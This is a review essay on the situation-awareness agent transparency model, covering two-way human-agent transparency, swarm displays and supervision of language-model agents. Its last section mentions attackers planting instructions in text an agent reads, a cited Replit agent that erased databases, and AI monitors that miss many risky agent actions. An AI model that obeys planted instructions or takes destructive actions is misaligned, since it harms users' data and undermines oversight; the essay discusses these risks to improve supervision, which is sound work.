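In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen's group reviewed the experiments with the Autonomous Squad Member, RoboLeader and IMPACT and concluded that the 2014 model might not be enough for complex military missions. The model covered what an agent should report about itself but not what the agent should know about the human, which Lyons had included in 2013.

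The 2014 model also left out who is responsible for what. Suppose the operator at the coastal base thinks the agent is watching the patrol boat, and the agent has left the boat to the operator. Even if the agent fully reported its plans for the drones at all three levels, neither would discover that nobody was watching the boat.

Third, the 2014 model omitted change. A plan, its reasons and its predictions all shift during a mission, and a change in one affects the others. The model listed the contents of a report but did not describe how they affect one another.

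Chen's group also expected agents to become better at learning from people. They say the revised model is most relevant to agents that can learn from human input, or at least understand it.

### How the dynamic model works

The revision, called the dynamic SAT model, treats the three levels (goals and actions, reasoning, and projections) as linked parts of the agent's decision-making. Chen's group illustrates the links with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign.

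| Link | What happens | The vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and actions → projections | Choosing a plan limits the outcomes the agent expects | It heads for the tree, so it expects to reach the tree and not the sign |
| Goals and actions → reasoning | The plan determines which constraints matter | It considers only what affects the trip to the tree |
| Reasoning → projections | A new constraint changes the forecast | It meets an obstruction and revises what it expects |
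| Projections → reasoning | Experience changes what the agent takes into account | When it turns to the sign, it allows for the obstruction |
| Reasoning → goals and actions | Better knowledge of the constraints suggests another plan | It picks a route that avoids the obstruction |
| Projections → goals and actions | A failed prediction triggers replanning | It gets stuck in mud, and getting out becomes its new goal |

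The first three links feed forward from the plan to its expected results, and the last three feed back from the results to the plan. The mud triggers both processes. The vehicle hasn't reached the sign, contrary to its prediction, so it changes its goal, which brings new constraints and a new prediction.

An operator who last looked at the screen before the mud would have an outdated picture of all three parts. The dynamic model implies that a display should show such changes but doesn't specify how. In *Navigating Team Cognition* (2023), Carraway, Chang and colleagues similarly criticize the 2014 model for not explaining how to highlight changes or how people and agents might negotiate over them.

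The human enters this cycle through what Chen's group call a "privileged loop". The agent has to detect an obstruction for itself, but a person can step in at any time to change the plan, question a reason or correct a prediction. The agent's reports can in turn alter the human's decisions.

### Dropping constraint z

Chen's group gives the example of an operator who tells an agent to ignore one of its three constraints, x, y, and z. Suppose that x is a drone's battery reserve, y is the strongest wind it can fly in, and z, the one to ignore, is a no-fly zone around a helicopter pad. The agent sends the drone around the pad, a route that will get it to the fuel pier in six minutes. The operator has heard over the radio that the helicopter has left and won't be back until six o'clock.

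If the operator can only accept or reject plans, the agent learns very little from a rejection of this one. The next proposal may use a different drone but will still go around the pad. If the operator can remove z, the change affects every stage of the cycle. The agent no longer reasons about the pad, chooses the direct route, and now predicts an arrival in four minutes. The operator can check that prediction before approving the plan.

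None of this strictly requires the 2018 dynamic model, since operators of the IMPACT station can already correct an agent's assumptions. Under that model, however, the human should give reasons as well as instructions. For example, an operator who tells an agent to ignore z could add that the helicopter is away until six. A capable agent could then drop z from every other drone's plan and restore it at six without another instruction.

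### What the operator makes visible, and how

For the exchange to work, the operator has to reveal their goal, their priorities, what they know that the agent doesn't, and which tasks they are handling themselves. They can do this through several channels, some of which take no deliberate effort.

| Channel | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Editing constraints or priorities | The operator switches off the no-fly zone | Covers only what the designer anticipated |
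| Answering the agent's questions | "Is the person at the door an intruder?" | Interrupts other work |
| Chat or speech | "The helicopter is away until six" | Takes time, and the agent may misunderstand |
| Behaviour the agent observes | The operator keeps choosing the fastest drone | Several motives fit the same action |
| Physiological sensing | An eye tracker suggests that the operator is overloaded | Noisy, and intrudes on privacy |

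In 2018, Chen's group thought a chat box would require either extensive operator training or an agent that understood ordinary language well. Language models have since made such an agent practical, but typing a sentence still takes longer than switching off a constraint, and an operator with half a minute to decide may not have time to type.

People may also not think to use a communication channel. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues' Army report *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (2022) describes a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues in which participants guided a robot through a congested area and each side could question the other. Most participants answered the robot, some only after finishing what they were doing, but nobody asked it anything. They thought they could tell how it was doing by watching it, and their explanations revealed misconceptions about how it worked.

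An agent that relies on watching people can misinterpret their actions. The Autonomous Squad Member, for example, mistook soldiers crawling under an obstacle for soldiers under fire. Showing the operator the agent's inferences lets them correct such errors, but also gives them one more thing to check.

The operator can also be wrong. If the helicopter is coming back early, removing z sends the drone into its path. An agent that accepts every correction adds such mistakes to the plan, but questioning corrections takes up more of the operator's time.

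The experiments have not measured operators' loss of privacy. An agent that infers a person's priorities or fatigue creates a record that an employer could use to judge them. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, engineers at the consultancy Synoptix, suggest in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) that organisations could monitor operators for unusual patterns of accepting decisions. This might reveal someone who approves everything without reading it, but operators who know they are being monitored might reject a few good plans to look attentive. Designers can at least limit the data they collect. Wright and colleagues, for example, recorded where participants looked but took no video of their eyes or faces.

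### A robot that asks questions

Lakhmani, a co-author of the 2018 paper, called the dynamic model "untested" and ran an experiment on parts of it in a doctoral dissertation, *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019). Forty participants each completed four scenarios of about six minutes with a simulated robot. The robot searched a building while the participant watched the area outside and clicked a button to identify people, vehicles and intruders as they appeared.

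In half of the scenarios, the robot periodically asked the participant to confirm their current priority. Independently of this, the robot displayed either only its own goal, reasoning and prediction, or also its understanding of the participant's goal, reasoning and prediction.

| | Robot did not ask | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications (of 28) | 26.94 | 26.49 |
| Missed events | 0.84 | 1.15 |
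| How alive the robot seemed (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.87 |
| How likeable it seemed (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 3.33 |
| How intelligent it seemed (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.91 |

All five differences are statistically reliable, though small. People missed more events when the robot asked questions, but they also liked it more and thought it more intelligent. Awareness, trust, workload ratings and reaction times did not reliably change. Lakhmani had expected the questions to improve awareness, but asking people about their priorities did not make them pay more attention to the things that should shape those priorities.

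The loss was small, about half an identification in 28, but the task was easy enough that people got nearly everything right. Lakhmani suggests that spoken answers might remove the problem, since speaking interferes less than clicking with a task that already involves looking and clicking.

Displaying the robot's understanding of the participant had no reliable effect of its own on any measure. Scores for understanding and prediction were somewhat higher with the display (p = .07), but the dissertation gives identical test results for the two, which may be a copying error. The questions reduced correct identifications only when this display was absent. Lakhmani attributes this to the display also taking some attention, which cancelled out the advantage of working with a robot that didn't ask questions. The result therefore doesn't mean that the display helped people cope with the questions.

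### When the robot replies

Wright and colleagues used a similar task to study what happens after the participant answers the robot. When someone entered the area, the robot asked the participant whether it had correctly judged who that person was and what they were doing. The participant could confirm the judgement or choose a correction from three options. The exchange ended there for 15 participants, but for the other 17 the robot then reported whether it agreed with their answer. Everyone completed one quiet scenario and one busy one, in which people and vehicles appeared twice as often.

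The robot's reply seems to have made the other task harder. Participants who received replies identified 59 per cent of the people in the area, compared with 73 per cent for those who did not. In the busy scenario, they took 6.0 seconds to identify an armed person, compared with 4.0 seconds. Trust, awareness and the accuracy of people's answers to the robot did not differ between the groups.

These results are only suggestive. The difference in response time was statistically significant (p = .022), but it was one of many comparisons, and the difference in identifications could easily be due to chance (p = .12). Because the groups were small, the researchers interpreted medium and large effects as real even when they were not significant, but small groups can also produce large differences by chance.

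The workload results conflict. People who received replies blinked for longer, which Wright and colleagues took as a sign of greater mental workload. But overall NASA-TLX scores were similar, and people without replies reported more physical demand. The researchers suggest that the replies made people feel more competent, so they didn't notice the extra effort.

This experiment can't show whether two-way communication is better than one-way, because both groups answered the robot's questions. The report says that earlier work demonstrated the benefits of two-way communication, but one of its two citations is the 2018 paper, which only predicted them. The participants' answers also had no effect on the simulation. A reply might be worth two seconds if it stopped someone from giving the robot a mistaken correction, but mistaken corrections did no harm in this experiment.

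### Messages in a shared kitchen

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested two-way messaging between people and an agent built on a language model. In an online experiment, 68 people each worked with the agent to prepare burgers in a real-time cooking game. Messages could pass in both directions, in one direction or not at all, depending on the participant's group. The researchers also varied whether the agent had "theory of mind", meaning it inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its behaviour.

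Teams performed worse with two-way messages than in the other conditions. Most participants felt that messages added to their burden and tended to overlook them while busy cooking. They judged what the agent was doing mainly from its behaviour. The agent's theory of mind did not significantly improve team performance, but people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them.

Doing without messages is easier in a kitchen, because each cook can see what the other is carrying. Someone supervising drones from an operations centre sees much less of what the drones do. The agent also can't learn a fact such as the helicopter's departure by watching the operator, however closely. Zhang and colleagues' result is a good reason not to make operators discuss what both sides can already see, but it provides little evidence about sharing knowledge that only one side has.

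### How much remains untested

None of these three experiments tested the situation in the x, y and z example, where the human knows something that should change the agent's plan. In the two robot experiments, people mainly confirmed or corrected the robot's picture of them or their surroundings. In the cooking game, they coordinated actions that both sides could see.

The links between plans, reasons and predictions have also not been tested as a guide to designing displays. None of these studies compared a screen that highlights what has changed since the operator last looked with one that shows only the current plan. Nor did any of them test whether showing who is responsible for each task prevents gaps like the one that left the patrol boat unwatched.

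The idea that agents benefit from human input has better support. Wright and colleagues cite two studies in which robots performed better when they could get information from people. Whether the gain justifies the human's effort during a mission is a separate question. The 2018 Army Research Laboratory release *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* presents as a hypothesis Chen's statement that human transparency "should support the agent's planning and performance". Chen also called two-way transparency "quite challenging to implement in real time".

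Chen's group hoped that two-way communication would also reduce bias towards an agent's advice. They cite a 1997 flight-planning study by Smith, McCoy and Layton, in which 36 per cent of people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves went on to choose it. To reduce this bias, operators could state their priorities before the agent recommends anything. This would probably help most with unfamiliar missions, where a recommendation can easily shape what the operator looks for.

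A direct test of the model would give every participant an agent that explains its plans but sometimes obeys an outdated constraint. One group could only accept or reject plans, a second could also switch constraints off, and a third could also tell the agent why. If the third group did no better than the second over a series of missions, the human's explanations would have added nothing to the control that switching constraints off already provides. Some of the messages that participants receive should be false, so that the experiment also measures how many good plans false messages spoil.

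### Is the agent a teammate?

Chen's group justify the revised model by saying that agents are changing from tools into teammates. Members of a good human team know each other's roles, skills and habits, so they can predict what a colleague will do and coordinate without discussing every step. To work this way, agents must understand people as well as be understood by them.

Carraway and colleagues want to replace the "operator model", in which people explicitly control the system, with a "teammate model", in which agents make certain decisions themselves. People could then concentrate on the team's work instead of supervising the agents. The argument is strongest when one person would have too many decisions to approve, as may happen with a dozen vehicles.

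Carraway and colleagues propose a shared display called Goal Terrain, which would show the team's goals, how they depend on each other, and where events have departed from the plan. In their example, one person, two ground robots and a drone must check a road for a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The drone can look for a remote detonator or watch for an ambush, but not both. If the team finds several packages, the system might suggest bringing in more resources, or slowing or diverting the convoy. People could also relax a constraint to open up new options. They have not yet tested the display.

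An objection to two-way transparency is that the human remains a supervisor and needs control more than mutual disclosure. Chen's group acknowledges that the human is often the final authority, especially in military settings, where combat adds complexity and safety concerns. Their model reflects this by letting the human change the agent's decisions, while the agent can only inform the human's. Commanders can also hold an operator, but not a planning agent, responsible for a bad decision.

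Calling an agent a teammate may blur that responsibility. Wright and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Hinds and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. People rated Lakhmani's questioning robot as more alive, likeable and intelligent, though not more human-like, but they missed more events when working with it. A designer who judged teamwork by those ratings would have kept the questions despite the missed events.

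Mutual understanding also doesn't settle disagreements. Larwood and colleagues treat the person and the machine in a human-autonomy team as having separate decision loops that may run at very different speeds, and warn that the operator's intent can conflict with the machine's goals. In their hypothetical example, an air traffic controller has to fit an unplanned landing into the schedule. An AI system recommends a new landing order, but the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand. The controller may start to ignore the system, or may accept its advice without understanding it. Telling the system more about the controller's thinking would solve neither problem, because the controller needs a stable recommendation and the freedom to use another plan.

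Present evidence supports control more strongly than disclosure. Operators can already correct an agent by editing its constraints, whereas experiments on fuller two-way exchanges found drawbacks and little measurable benefit beyond how people felt about the agent. But control alone can be laborious. An operator who can't tell the agent that the helicopter is away until six may have to remove the same no-fly zone from each new plan, then remember to restore it. Disclosure is worth the effort when it saves such work. Similarly, answering an agent's question is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the agent does next, which was not possible in Wright and colleagues' simulation.

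## Showing a swarm's collective state and intent

Correcting one agent's constraints takes a few seconds, but an operator with fifty agents may never correct most of them. Even a second agent makes a difference. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 undergraduates worked with agents that either recommended uncrewed vehicles for a search or kept a ship on its path. The students dealt with one agent at a time or monitored two at once, with the same total number of tasks.

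| | One at a time | Two at once |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 25.0 | 16.6 |
| Feeling out of the loop | 12.7 | 15.9 |

All three differences are statistically reliable. Students who monitored two agents at once also rated their awareness lower when the agents were of different types (15.1) than when they were of the same type (18.2), perhaps because they had to keep in mind how each type worked.

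In a second experiment, with 22 students, the agents either gave only their results or also showed their reasoning. Showing the reasoning raised accuracy from about 75 to 82 per cent, lowered workload and improved self-rated awareness. However, this approach doesn't scale to large numbers of agents. The harbour planner's full report ran to more than a hundred words, so 200 drones reporting in the same detail would produce over 20,000 words, more than an hour's reading. The operator needs one report about the whole group, and no robot in a swarm can give it.

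### What a swarm has to report

In a swarm in the strict sense, each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours, and the group's behaviour arises from the robots' combined actions. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes three such rules, taken from a model of animal groups. A robot moves away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards those that are far away, and otherwise flies in the same direction as those around it. These rules are enough to produce a flock, but no robot stores the flock's route or a reason for taking it. RoboLeader could give reasons for its robots' routes because it had worked out the routes itself.

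Some swarms also make choices. When honeybees need a new nest, scouts visit possible sites and return to recruit other bees, until enough of them support one site. Roundtree and colleagues simulated drones that choose between sites this way. Each drone starts uncommitted and may come to favour a site it has visited or heard about. The group commits to a site once 30 per cent of the drones favour it, and starts to move there at 50 per cent.

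The three SAT levels can be restated for such a group:

- Level 1 is its current state, including where the robots are, how many support each option, and how far they agree.
- Level 2 is the influences driving it, such as the quality of each site, its distance, and any commands from the operator.
- Level 3 is where the group will settle, when, and how certain that is.

Suppose that 200 small drones at the coastal base are choosing a place from which to watch the harbour. A report on all three levels might read:

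> 50 drones favour the water tower, 30 favour the crane, and 120 are undecided. The crane has the better view but is further away, so fewer drones have returned from it. The swarm will probably choose the tower in about three minutes.

The second sentence describes a bias in the process that no drone detects. If only flight time matters, a drone can return from a site 100 metres away four times as often as from one 400 metres away, so it has four times as many chances to recruit others. The swarm can therefore choose a nearby site over a better one farther away. An operator who knows this can send more drones to look at the crane before the swarm commits.

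Designers can also correct the bias in the algorithm. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test of two algorithms, one that allowed for distance and one that considered only a site's value. The one that allowed for distance was slower, but it was 57 per cent more accurate on hard decisions, in which the best sites were further away.

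Level 3 forecasts are harder to provide for a swarm than for a planner. Drones that join a site's supporters then recruit others, so a small early lead can grow quickly. A forecast is therefore least certain when support is evenly divided, which is also when the operator has the best chance of changing the result.

Other researchers have proposed ways to extend the SAT model to swarms. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a framework by Hepworth and colleagues that builds on the model and treats transparency as having several dimensions. It also describes a later scheme from Hepworth's group, Onto4MAT, which gives people and machines a shared set of concepts so that information can flow both ways. These proposals address what information people and swarms should exchange, but do not establish how well an operator could use it.

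### What each display hides

A designer can draw every robot, summarise their positions with a shape or density map, or show only the state of the group's decision.

| Display | What it shows well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot | Movement, gaps and stragglers | How many robots support each option |
| Shape or density | The group's position, size and direction | Stragglers, or a split into two groups |
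| State of the decision | Agreement, and how close the group is to a choice | Where each robot is, and whether any are lost |

A summary shape can be badly misleading when a swarm splits. If half the drones are at one end of the harbour and half are 400 metres away at the other, an ellipse around all of them is centred 200 metres from either group, where there may be no drones. A density map would show the split but might leave out three drones drifting out to sea.

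None of the three displays reveals a compromised robot well. Suppose an attacker takes over one drone and makes it report that a poor site is excellent. The drone changes the share of supporters by only half a percentage point, and on a map of every robot it moves like the others. But its false reports may recruit other drones, which then recruit more. To catch it, a display would have to flag any drone whose reports disagree with those of others that visited the same site.

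The best display also depends on the task. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* summarises an experiment in which people predicted a swarm's future state from four displays. They were most accurate when they saw every robot or an ellipse around the swarm's centre, and less accurate with only a few "leader" robots. The ellipse needs much less data than showing every robot, which matters over a weak radio link. In another experiment, people did worse with abstract displays when guiding a swarm to one place while avoiding others. This is unsurprising, since steering past an obstacle depends on where the outermost robots are.

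Operators may also need to switch between displays. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that heat maps and similar summaries can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults. Alerts could prompt them to look, but only for problems that the software can detect. In one experiment that Roundtree and colleagues reviewed, a display signalled changes in a swarm's state through colour, text, speech and vibration, and operators identified 99.9 per cent of the signals.

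According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on the use of swarms in emergencies, choosing what a swarm makes visible is an ethical and political question. For example, a map showing that drones have searched 95 per cent of a flooded town might not show that the rest is a single poor neighbourhood. The report argues that people should make such choices openly and be able to challenge them. But an operator who never sees which streets were missed has little reason to object, and the report also raises the question of whether operators can recognise when a system's picture has become inadequate.

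### Two hundred dots or one icon

The main experiment in Roundtree and colleagues' *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* compared a display showing every drone with one showing the state of each group's decision. Each participant supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones searching a city for the most valuable sites. Each group had to choose a site, move there, and then choose again.

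The first display showed all 800 drones as dots, coloured by whether they were uncommitted, favouring a site, or committed to one. The second replaced each group's dots with a single icon divided into quarters. Each quarter represented a stage of the decision and grew brighter as more drones reached that stage. Each site's icon showed the site's value in green and the strength of its support in blue. With both displays, participants could open windows with exact figures and tell a group to investigate a site, abandon it, or settle on it.

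The analysis covered 28 people with each display. The researchers also ran the same algorithm without an operator.

| | Every drone | Group icons |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% |
| Decisions that chose the best site | 75% | 88% |
| The same, with no operator | 74% | 75% |
| Time per decision | 4.3 min | 4.0 min |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 62 | 57 |

People using the icons knew more, chose better and decided slightly faster than people who saw every drone, and all three differences are statistically reliable. Compared with the swarm working alone, people who saw every drone sped up decisions by about half a minute but chose the best site hardly more often. People using the icons chose it about 14 percentage points more often than the swarm did alone.

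The awareness scores cover all three of Endsley's levels. Perception improved most, from 59 to 92 per cent, on questions such as which groups were investigating a site. Such questions are slow to answer by counting coloured dots. Prediction also improved, from 65 to 90 per cent, on questions such as whether support for a site would fall.

Factors other than the icons may explain some of the advantage. The two displays came from separate studies at different universities, so participants were not randomly assigned to one. The display that showed every drone also labelled groups with Roman numerals and sites with ordinary numbers in similar boxes, which the researchers think may have confused people.

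The icons did not work fully as intended either. Icon users relied heavily on the windows with exact figures, which 16 of the 24 awareness questions required. They also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw every drone (p = .04), although their overall workload was slightly lower. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that watching the dots move may have let people see a decision forming, while icon users had to work it out. They propose a simpler icon that shows only the leading stage and site, such as "F8" for "favouring site 8". This would be quicker to read but would look the same whether site 8 had a large lead or was barely ahead of site 9.

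The follow-up study, *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, tested each of the two displays with two algorithms. One algorithm could reach agreement by itself, while the other left the operator to build agreement and make the final choice. No combination was best on every measure, so how much an operator needs to see depends partly on how much of the decision the swarm can make without help.

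In the main experiment, a few drones sometimes got lost when their group moved and kept exploring a site the operator had told the group to abandon. The display still showed some support for that site, so operators may have thought the command had failed and sent it again. Roundtree and colleagues suggest reporting the support as zero, or removing lost drones from the display after a while. Either change would prevent the repeated commands but would hide the fact that drones are missing. A separate count, such as "3 drones lost", would avoid both problems.

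### Waiting for a swarm to settle

Repeating a command can do more harm to a swarm than to a single robot. Most robots perform worse the longer their operator neglects them, but a swarm needs time to stabilise between instructions, so a short period of neglect can improve its performance. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) calls this effect "neglect benevolence".

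Suppose a swarm is flying east and the operator orders it north. The drones that receive the order first turn, and their neighbours gradually turn with them. Ten seconds later, half the drones are heading north and half are still heading east, so on average the swarm is flying north-east. The operator thinks the swarm has turned too little and orders it north-west to compensate. Some drones now turn past north while others are still flying east. The swarm stretches out and may split, and if it settles, it will be flying north-west instead of north. If the operator had waited, the first order would have turned the whole swarm north.

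To avoid this mistake, an operator has to know whether a swarm is ignoring a command or still responding to it. The display could show "Turning north: half the drones aligned, about 15 seconds to go", which combines the current state with a prediction. Roundtree and colleagues' drones could receive commands only when they returned to their base, so the display that showed every drone marked each request to investigate a site as active until ten drones had acknowledged it.

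Predictions can also make up for communication delays. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators controlled a swarm over a delayed link. Those who saw predictions of where each robot would be in 20 seconds performed as well as people with no delay. In another experiment they describe, people recognised good swarm performance sooner with a display that helped them see the robots as a group than with one that showed only positions. The group display also helped them learn when to give a command.

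Sometimes the operator should hardly intervene. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* describes an experiment in which operators steered a swarm through various environments. The swarm needed help to get through narrow passages and around obstacles, but it performed worse when operators controlled it so much that they kept its own algorithm from working. In a study of robots choosing between sites, a little human influence worked best when the robots' information was reliable, but they needed a lot when it was inaccurate or incomplete. A display that showed how reliable the site reports were would help an operator decide how much to intervene.

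### How many robots can one person supervise?

The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how much of the operator's time each robot needs. If every drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person can manage 20 at most. If the drones work in groups of 20 and each group needs the same 30 seconds, the limit rises to 400, provided no drone needs individual attention.

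The number of robots may also change during a mission, as some fail and others join. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on 34 people online. Participants watched seven-second clips of flocks of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

After a small decrease in flock size, people tended to rate their workload higher than they did for a flock of the same size that had not changed since the previous clip. After a small increase, they tended to rate it lower. Changes of eight or more drones mostly removed this pattern, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues conclude that workload lingers after a small reduction and that a large change resets it. They suggest adding robots a few at a time and, where possible, removing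 many at once.

A simpler explanation for the ratings is that participants may have repeated a rating when two clips looked much alike, such as giving a workload of 5 for 12 drones and again for 10. This would produce the same pattern for small changes, and the pattern would disappear when the flock changed too much to ignore. The study also reports no significance tests for these patterns. It provides little evidence about supervising a swarm through a summary display, because its task was to notice one missing drone among many, which software could often do automatically.

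The best-known field test is the OFFSET programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can. In November 2021, at an Army training site built like a small town, one "swarm commander" at a time directed a mix of drones and ground robots in shifts of one to three and a half hours. The main shifts that the researchers analysed involved 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

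The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Vehicles with the same job shared a colour, and pointing at one brought up an icon with its battery level, equipment, task and radio link. The commander could start a prepared mission plan with a single action or call a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and let the software choose the vehicles. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that removing unnecessary information from the display also helped keep the workload down.

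Adams and colleagues estimated workload every few seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Only 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates reached the level they defined as overload. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. According to Adams, each spell lasted three to five minutes.

These figures are probably a poor measure of how hard the display was to read. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. That estimate could not rise when the screen became crowded. There were also only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week.

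OFFSET's vehicles were not strictly a swarm either, because a central program assigned many of their tasks and people had written the mission plans beforehand. The commander could therefore consult a plan, unlike someone watching a flock or a colony of drones. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct many vehicles, but it did not test whether that person can understand behaviour that nobody planned.

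The commanders' accounts are more useful for designing displays. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. It had been assigning both real and simulated drones, so the commander had to pick out simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. On another occasion, position reports fell at least half a minute behind, and the commander, who said "We were flying blind," kept assigning tasks without knowing accurately where the vehicles were. A summary of a swarm can look complete even when it is based on old reports, so it should show how old they are and how that affects the accuracy of the positions on the map.

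Other tests have involved far fewer vehicles. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots successfully supervised four uncrewed aircraft in complex simulated situations. Four aircraft that each need separate decisions may be more work to supervise than a hundred that share a few tactics, so the difference in numbers doesn't necessarily reflect the pilots' ability.

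At OFFSET, the operator also had teammates who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the central program. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second team in the programme that divided the work further. Its commander followed the mission without directly controlling the swarm, an operator turned the plan into tactics, and a "health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual robots. This lets the operator use a summary display while someone else looks for the stragglers and faults the display leaves out.

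## Applying the three levels to language-model agents

Many people now supervise software agents at work and, like the operator of a swarm, face more activity than one person can follow. These agents are language models connected to tools. Given a goal, the model writes a plan, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. Several agents may share a job. Armed forces are also buying such systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options.

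One person often supervises several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers, eight of whom usually ran three coding sessions at a time. They tended to start another job while waiting for the first. The paper cites an estimate that a single request produces about a dozen actions and 3,200 words. Reading that much takes about 13 minutes, or 40 minutes for three agents.

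### Migrating a customer database

Suppose that a shop asks an agent to move 240,000 customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. At level 1 of the SAT model, the agent reports its current step and next action:

> Step 6 of 9: merging duplicate customer records. Next: switch the website to the new database.

The supervisor can see that the job is on schedule, but not what the agent counts as a duplicate. Level 2 adds the reason, the constraints and the instructions the agent is following:

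> The new database allows one customer per email address, and 3,000 records share an address with one other record. The project's instruction file includes "remove duplicates". The website must be running by 6 a.m.

The supervisor knows that many couples share an email address but have separate accounts, so these records are not duplicates. The supervisor may also remember that a colleague wrote the instruction file for a different job.

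The source of an instruction matters more for language-model agents than for the harbour drones. An agent may take instructions from the user's request, from a standing file, or from text it reads during the task, where an attacker can plant them. A level 2 report should therefore give the source of each important instruction as well as its content.

Level 3 covers the expected effect, whether the supervisor can undo it, and what the agent is unsure of:

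> Merging will leave 238,500 customers. You can restore the old records until step 9 wipes the old server, but doing so after the website switches will lose new orders. This plan assumes that two records with the same email address belong to one person. I have not tested the backup.

The supervisor can now stop the merge and insist on a test of the backup before step 9. The SAT model has no separate category for reversibility, but it fits among the predicted consequences. Reversibility deserves its own line because software can destroy a great deal with one command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites a Replit agent that erased databases.

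### What current interfaces show

Today's interfaces show plenty of level 1 information and much less of level 3.

| Level | What interfaces usually show | What they often leave out or bury |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plan, each action, screenshots, changed files | Which of the many actions matter |
| 2 | Running text about the agent's reasoning | The constraints, and where each instruction came from |
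| 3 | A request for approval before some risky actions | The expected effect, how to undo it, and the agent's assumptions |

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web. The interface shows a plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of them noticed. The estimate was in the record, but the interface did not present it as an assumption to check.

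*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) defines transparency as knowing how an agent works, what it is doing and why. This definition covers levels 1 and 2 but omits the predictions in level 3.

People notice the lack of level 3 most when an action is irreversible. In the student study *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all participants were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first. But those who wanted to approve emails did not want to be interrupted while the agent searched their files. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the amount of oversight to the impact of an action. Logging may be enough for ordinary browsing, while deletions and payments need a preview or explicit approval. The paper also recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and other reversible steps.

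Timing matters for level 2 as well. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people found an agent's reasoning most helpful after a run, when they wanted to know what had gone wrong. If the agent has already wiped the old server by then, it is too late to undo the customer merge.

### Few experiments, and none that separates the levels

No published experiment seems to compare SAT levels 1, 2 and 3 in reports from a language-model agent. The closest scheme, in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, covers virtual assistants as well as robots, but it is conceptual. It also places goals in level 2 and planned actions in level 3, whereas the SAT model places both in level 1.

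*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Endsley's theory of situation awareness but tests AI monitors instead of people. A monitor reads an agent's work and picks out decisions that the user should check. One test used real coding sessions, cut off before the user objected to something the agent did. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. Organising the evidence into a graph of linked behaviours usually helped the monitors. But on these sessions, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, so a supervisor could not rely on such a monitor to flag everything important.

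A few small experiments have used human participants. In the last of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge the web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. One display showed the usual record of steps, and the other added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. These additions correspond roughly to the constraints in level 2 and the uncertainty in level 3.

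People found errors faster with the fuller display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Their accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display and accepted only two more right answers with the fuller one. The Australian experiments with uncrewed vehicles produced the same pattern.

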